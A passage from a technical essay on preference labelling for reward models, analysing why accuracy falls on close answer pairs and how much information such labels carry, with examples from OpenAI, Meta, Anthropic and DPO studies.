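For OpenAI's comparison of two policies, the same bounds put the ceiling on accuracy between 71% and 82% for the supervised model's pairs and between 60% and 72% for the human-feedback model's pairs. A lower ceiling could explain the larger reward model's entire 7-point drop in accuracy. But the second range is based on an imprecise agreement rate, so the change in the ceiling could be much smaller.

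### Other causes of falling accuracy

A reward model may lose accuracy because it has become worse at ranking answers, even if labellers find the pairs as easy as before. On helpfulness pairs, for example, Meta's safety model beat guessing by less than half as much as its helpfulness model did at every rating. The difference in percentage points was largest on the clearest pairs, where the safety model was 64.6% accurate and the helpfulness model 80.7%. Narrowing gaps should instead move more pairs into the weaker ratings and leave accuracy on the clearest pairs roughly unchanged.

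Developers could look for these patterns by publishing accuracy at each rating for every batch. Batches can be compared this way only if the ratings keep the same meaning, and people use rating scales differently. OpenAI therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each labeller, above which it expected that person's choices to agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. It used only choices above these thresholds to decide which reward model to keep. Accuracy on such a filtered set could stay high even as close pairs became more common.

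Distribution shift can also lower the reward model's accuracy, because the model has to score replies unlike those it was trained on. After one version of Meta's character model overfitted to its reward model, Nie and colleagues began to worry if the reward model scored a new version higher in more than 65% of comparisons, and they now aim for about 60%. If distribution shift is the only problem, labellers should agree as often as before, and training the reward model on the new pairs should restore its accuracy.

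Harder prompts are more difficult to distinguish from a narrowing gap, because they can also lower labeller agreement and reward-model accuracy. Frick and colleagues tested this with automatic judges. They sampled 32 answers to each question from a single model and paired right answers with wrong ones, so the gap in correctness was always the same. Athene-RM-70B picked the right answer in 79% of pairs for the MATH competition problems, but in only 59% for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Claude 3.5, prompted to act as a judge, scored 86% on MATH and 63% on GPQA.

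In a comparison by Frick and colleagues, all 13 reward models were worse at separating right from wrong answers when the answers came from GPT-4o-mini than when they came from the weaker Llama-3-8B, even though the gap in correctness was the same. The stronger model's mistakes may be more subtle. But the researchers mostly dropped questions that a model answered correctly more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, so the questions left for GPT-4o-mini were probably harder, which could also explain the result.

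### Repeated labels on the same pairs

Asking several people to judge the same pairs would help to separate these causes. Developers could measure agreement separately for the early and late pairs in a mixed batch like the one suggested earlier, then retrain the reward model on late pairs or give the labellers extra time, expert advice or a chance to discuss the answers.

| Main cause of the fall in accuracy | Agreement on late pairs | After retraining on late pairs | After helping the labellers |
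|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller quality gaps | Lower | Accuracy stays low | Late pairs still lag behind early ones |
| Harder prompts | Lower | Accuracy recovers little | Agreement on late pairs catches up |
| Distribution shift | Unchanged | Accuracy recovers | Little change |
| Reward model too weak | Unchanged | Accuracy recovers little | Little change |

Several causes may operate at once, which would make real results harder to interpret. Disagreement can also come from lasting differences in taste, as with the rhyming poems and mnemonics. Asking the same labellers again would reveal this, because each would repeat their choice.

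Comparing single labels with majority votes helps show how the gaps are distributed across pairs. On part of OpenAI's training data, individual labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, and labellers and researchers were equally reliable, the majority vote would raise agreement from 72% to 78%. If 44% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin flips, agreement would be 72% with or without the majority vote. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case, which suggests that many disagreements were over pairs with a real but modest gap.

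Measuring average agreement takes far fewer labels than finding out which answer is better in each pair. By Lee's formula, reliably detecting a preference takes about 2.63/δ² decisive judgements, where δ is the distance of the true preference rate from 50%. That is about 46 judgements for a pair with a gap of 1.05 and 91 for a pair with a gap of 0.71. Measuring average agreement takes only two labels per pair. If every gap shrank from 1.05 to 0.71, agreement would fall from about 62% to 56%. A 90% chance of detecting this fall would require about 1,500 early pairs and 1,500 late ones, or around 6,000 labels. Llama 2's last weekly batch alone contained almost 250,000 comparisons.

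Existing data often lack such repeats. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Lee studied, over 99.9% of prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to cover more pairs, but it drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to check the quality of their work. If developers filled a similar pool with pairs from every round, they could also use their routine quality checks to see whether agreement was falling.

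## What a label on a close pair is worth

Some developers discard close pairs. Anthropic left out comparisons in which crowdworkers stated the weakest preference, and Meta, for Llama 3, trained only on pairs whose chosen answer annotators had rated "better" or "significantly better". Yet an evenly matched pair is the most informative kind of comparison by a standard statistical measure. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a label's value depends on what developers want to learn from it, how much the two answers differ in content, and how the training method uses the result.

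### The information in one comparison

Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals, on average, about an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the quality gap Δ, and p = σ(Δ) is the probability that a judge picks the first answer. If Δ rises slightly, the log-probability of picking the first answer rises at a rate of 1 − p, and the log-probability of picking the second falls at a rate of p. The Fisher information is the average square of these rates:

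p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.10 at a gap of 2. With n labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). A hundred labels would give a standard error of 0.2 for a gap of 0, but 0.75 for a gap of 4.

Lopsided comparisons reveal little because their outcome is nearly certain. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe four players with skills of 201, 200, 199 and 0. The top two never meet, so ranking them depends on their games against the others. Both beat the weakest player practically every time, so those games don't help rank them. They beat the third player about 88% and 73% of the time, a difference that a few dozen games would reveal.

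### Close in quality or close in content

A reward model does not estimate a separate gap for each pair. It has to learn which features of an answer judges value, so that it can score answers nobody has labelled. In the simplest case the reward is linear, θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of the answer's features and θ holds their weights. If d is the difference between two answers' feature lists, the gap is θ · d, and one label's information about the weights is

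p(1 − p) · ddᵀ.

The outer product ddᵀ is a grid containing the product of every pair of entries of d, so halving all the feature differences divides each entry of the grid by four.

Suppose judges deduct one unit of reward for each element missing from a poem about the periodic table, and the reward model has to learn the size of this penalty. A judge compares a complete poem with one that lacks some elements.

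| Missing elements, and so quality gap | Chance of picking the complete poem | Information about the gap | Information about the penalty per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The last column would peak at a gap of about 2.4 elements if fractions were possible, and judges would pick the better poem 92% of the time at that gap. So when answers differ in only one respect, labels on pairs with fairly wide gaps give the most information about it, and labels on very close pairs give almost none.

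A label on two equally good answers can still be informative if the answers differ in several respects. Suppose one poem is a unit more accurate and the other a unit livelier, and judges value both qualities equally. The quality gap is zero, but the judges' choice is evidence about how they weigh accuracy against liveliness. If the poems differed by only a tenth of a unit in each quality, the gap would still be zero, but the label would carry a hundredth of the information.

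The value of a label on a close pair depends on how much the two samples differ in the features that affect the reward, not on how much their wording differs. For example, a label on two poems that differ only in the order of nitrogen and oxygen can teach a reward model a lot if the model represents the order of the elements.

For on-policy pairs, the average of ddᵀ is twice the covariance matrix of the policy's features, by the same argument that links the squared gap to reward variance. Reward variance measures spread only in the direction in which quality changes. If training narrows that spread but leaves answers varied in other ways, new labels provide less information about the overall scale of the reward but can still provide information about the relative weights of its features. If the policy instead produces near-duplicates, labels provide less information about both.

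In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used this information matrix to choose which pairs to label. Existing reward models judged answers from three language models. In each round the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, and a selection rule picked 125 to 1,000 pairs to label. Their best rules maximised the determinant of the combined information matrix, which favours pairs that have uncertain outcomes and differ from one another in content.

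These rules produced better reward models than choosing the pairs closest to 50–50 or those with the widest predicted gaps. The 50–50 rule improved most when the researchers allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. One plausible reason is that equally scored answers to the same prompt are often alike, while answers to different prompts rarely are.

### When labellers pay less attention

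The calculations so far assume that judges respond fully to the gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets their attention vary. In this model the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

h + aΔ,

where a is the attention that the labeller gives to the difference, and h covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. If q is the resulting chance of choosing the first answer, one label's information about the gap is a²q(1 − q). For choices near 50–50, halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

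A 55% preference could come from a gap of 0.2 and full attention, or from a gap of 2 and a tenth of the attention. The votes would look the same, but each label in the second case carries a hundredth as much information about the gap. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". More votes of the same kind cannot separate the two, because they depend only on aΔ, the product of attention and gap. A developer who selects evenly split pairs for their high Fisher information may therefore collect pairs whose important differences labellers overlook.

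Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model even when most labellers prefer the better answer in every pair. In an example from Xing, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer the best answer to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer the middle answer to the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the middle one wins 64%, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the middle answer first.

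Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds did not fit any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. This excess is small and weakens when ties count as half a win. It could also arise because visitors with different tastes and questions compared different models.

The evidence that judges differ in sensitivity is clearer. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive, so each of their labels on a close pair carried about 36 times as much information. A slow answer was also a sign of a close pair. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds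 when the gap was widest.

Developers could easily record response times, but these may indicate the quality gap less reliably when people read essays than when they look at bars. A labeller who skims past a factual error may choose quickly, and a long response takes time to read however large the quality gap is.

### Settling one pair or learning a general rule

Suppose developers want the majority vote on a single pair to favour the better answer with 95% probability. By the normal approximation, the number of votes needed is

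n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p)/(p − ½)².

Getting a reliably correct majority takes roughly 270 votes if 55% of judges prefer the better answer, and about 10 if 73% do. Lee's formula gives higher numbers because it requires a statistically significant result, which is a stricter test than a correct majority.

A vote on a pair with a reward gap of 0.2 gives slightly more Fisher information than a vote on a pair with a gap of 1 (0.25 compared with 0.20). But identifying the better answer requires a standard error smaller than the gap, so the closer pair needs far more precision. The benefit is also smaller, because choosing by one vote instead of at random raises the expected reward by Δ(p − ½), where Δ is the gap and p is the probability that the vote favors the better answer. This increase is 0.01 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.23 for a gap of 1, so a label on the close pair is worth about a twentieth as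 much for choosing between two particular answers.

Training a reward model rarely requires knowing for certain which response in a particular pair is better. If 270 pairs all differ in whether the elements are in the right order, one label on each can show whether judges care about order. Labeling many pairs once, rather than a few pairs repeatedly, also covers more prompts and more kinds of mistakes.

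Ranking many answers at once falls between these two purposes. Chen and colleagues studied players spaced roughly evenly in skill. Halving the spacing makes neighbours harder to separate, but it also gives each player about twice as many close, informative opponents, so the number of games needed per pair only doubles. Once the whole field spans less than about one unit, every opponent is already close, and halving the spacing quadruples that number. Answers from a single late-stage policy could well be in this second range.

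### Close pairs in reward-model training

OpenAI tested whether labels on close pairs were worth keeping. Its labellers rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones did, but the model was less accurate without them. Excluding the labels of people who agreed less often with the researchers did not help either. Low confidence is only a rough sign of a small quality gap, since a labeller can also be unsure about a large difference that is hard to check.

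The loss function helps explain why noisy labels can still be useful. When the gap is 0.2, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the worse answer 45% of the time. Averaged over those choices, the usual reward-model loss is lowest when the predicted gap is exactly 0.2. The wrong labels are part of the evidence that the gap is small, and removing them would make the gap look wider. This works only if the model averages over many similar pairs rather than memorising individual choices. OpenAI and Meta trained their reward models on each comparison once, and Meta found that longer training could lead to overfitting.

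For Llama 2, Meta kept the close pairs but treated them differently from the clear ones. It added a margin m to the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart. Meta set the margin to zero for pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" and raised it with each stronger rating, up to 1 in the small-margin version and 3 in the large-margin version. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy.

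| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were largest on the clearest pairs. The large margin lowered accuracy on the closest pairs by 0.2 points, which is too small a change to interpret. Meta considered accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the policy, which may explain why it accepted the trade-off. The margin also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

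Llama 3's stricter filter is harder to evaluate because it was one of many choices in a large project. It may suit a developer with enough comparisons to discard the close ones and lose little. OpenAI had far fewer comparisons, so each discarded label would have mattered more.

### Close pairs in direct policy training

In studies of DPO, wide gaps more often give better results. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 answer pairs scored by language models, into three groups by the difference in scores. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the gap, the better the resulting policy did on AlpacaEval 2.0.

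The training sets were all the same size, so this experiment measures the effect of replacing wide pairs with close ones, while OpenAI's test measured the effect of adding uncertain labels to the confident ones. The two results are compatible because a close pair can be less useful than a wide pair and still help. The difference in usefulness can be large. If feature differences shrink in proportion to the gap, 5,000 pairs with a gap of 0.2 give a linear reward model about as much information as 250 pairs with a gap of 1.

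Pang and colleagues suggest another reason for the poor results. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so training can lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls further. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is a particular risk when two answers share most of their wording, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. The experiment sorted pairs by score, not similarity, so it does not show how much of the harm came from similar content.

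Their method, MixDPO, uses the close pairs differently. It first applies DPO to the wider pairs, starting with the widest, and then runs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs, ignoring the rejected answers.

| Method, starting from Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
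| MixDPO, imitating pairs with the smallest score gap | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, with a higher threshold | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating about half of all pairs | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The best version did much better than DPO on this benchmark, but worse on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, where it won 16.6% of comparisons and DPO won 20.4%. The improvement on the first benchmark may come from having good answers to copy rather than from the preference labels, because imitating either of two almost equally good answers should help about as much. Imitating answers from half of the pairs removed nearly all of the benefit of preference training. The pairs with moderate quality gaps may have been more useful as comparisons, or the long final stage of imitation may have undone the effect of DPO.

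*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite, selecting pairs with small gaps because they produce larger gradients. But this gap is the difference between DPO's implicit rewards, which can be near zero even when two answers differ greatly in quality. Selecting such pairs focuses training on preferences the policy has not yet learned. It may also include mislabelled pairs, because a policy that has learned what judges value will show little or no preference for an answer that a judge chose by mistake.

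*AIR* (2025) favoured moderate margins between the two answers, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) stressed the quality of the chosen answer. If the chosen answer's quality matters most, a close pair of excellent answers could be better for DPO than a mediocre answer paired with a terrible one. Experiments that sort pairs only by their gap can miss this, because the average quality of the chosen answers may also change with the gap.

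### Unreliable comparisons

Labels are unreliable when the two answers are close in quality, and also when the judge cannot recognise a large difference. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) mainly studied the second problem in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They used small language models to write example solutions and compare answers for larger models, on tasks that included grade-school mathematics and database queries. They first trained the larger models on the flawed examples, then ran several rounds of DPO on the flawed comparisons.

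DPO brought little or no improvement. It helped when a judge with access to the correct answers made the comparisons for the mathematics problems, so the quality of the labels mattered. The best strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model also depended on label quality. With correct comparisons, a weak penalty worked best because it allowed large improvements. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty let the policy learn the judge's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from correcting errors it had picked up from the examples.

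Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to improve the examples. A model trained on half of the examples proposes new answers for the other half, and a judge compares each proposal with the original. If the judge prefers the proposal, it can replace the original, but at most 15% of the examples change per round. A fresh model then trains on the revised set. The method outperformed DPO in all four simulated settings they compared.

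For the mathematics problems, the method considered only proposals whose final answer differed from the original's, so it never compared two correct answers. A mistaken judgement also does limited damage, because it changes one example among many and the next model starts afresh.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people, who had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly at first and then levelled off. These results resembled those of the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could still judge these fairly simple answers under time pressure. The study is therefore better evidence about how to use doubtful labels than about how much less informative labels become when the quality gap is small.

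### Anthropic's equal-size comparison

The experiments above sort or corrupt existing data. For iterative training, the most important question is whether a fixed number of labels is worth more when some come from later, harder rounds. When Anthropic first tested this, the policy trained with the newer data did better, but it also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled version.

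One reward model was trained on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the project's initial model. Another was trained on the same total number, with about 15,000 each from the initial model, best-of-n sampling and later policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each reward model then guided the training of a 52-billion-parameter policy, with the same settings in both runs. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

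The newer pairs were the harder ones to predict, yet replacing two-thirds of the easier comparisons with them produced a better policy.

This test is stronger evidence of the labels' value than a reward model's accuracy, because it measures what developers want from the labels. It also gives developers a reason to keep collecting comparisons even when labellers find them harder. But the test does not isolate the effect of the quality gap, because the newer answers were also better on average, later crowdworkers may have been more skilled, and each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own comparison data. Anthropic had also removed the comparisons with the weakest stated preferences, so the test can't show whether the closest comparisons were worth keeping.

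Less predictable labels can be more valuable. Suppose judges value a complete poem at 2 units and the correct order of the elements at 1 unit. Early pairs differ only in completeness, so a perfect reward model predicts 88% of the judges' choices. Later, every poem is complete and pairs differ only in order, so the same model predicts 73%.

After 1,000 early labels, the standard error for the value of completeness is about 0.1. Another 1,000 would reduce it to 0.07 without changing any ranking, and would provide no information about order. As few as 10 labels on later pairs would usually show that judges prefer the correct order. The current policy always writes complete poems, so only the later labels can improve it further.

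Anthropic's estimate of how accuracy grows with the amount of data implies that giving up two-thirds of the comparisons from the initial model would lower accuracy on similar pairs by only about one and a half points. In exchange, the reward model gained about 30,000 comparisons of the better answers that a later policy would produce.

The advantage of fresh pairs should shrink if later rounds stop introducing new kinds of differences. Suppose the poems still differ only in order, but the mistakes become half as serious each round, so the feature difference and the gap both halve. If the gap starts at 1, the information in each label about the value of correct order falls from 0.20 to 0.06, then to 0.015. It would take about 3,300 labels from the second round, or 13,000 from the third, to provide as much information as 1,000 from the first.
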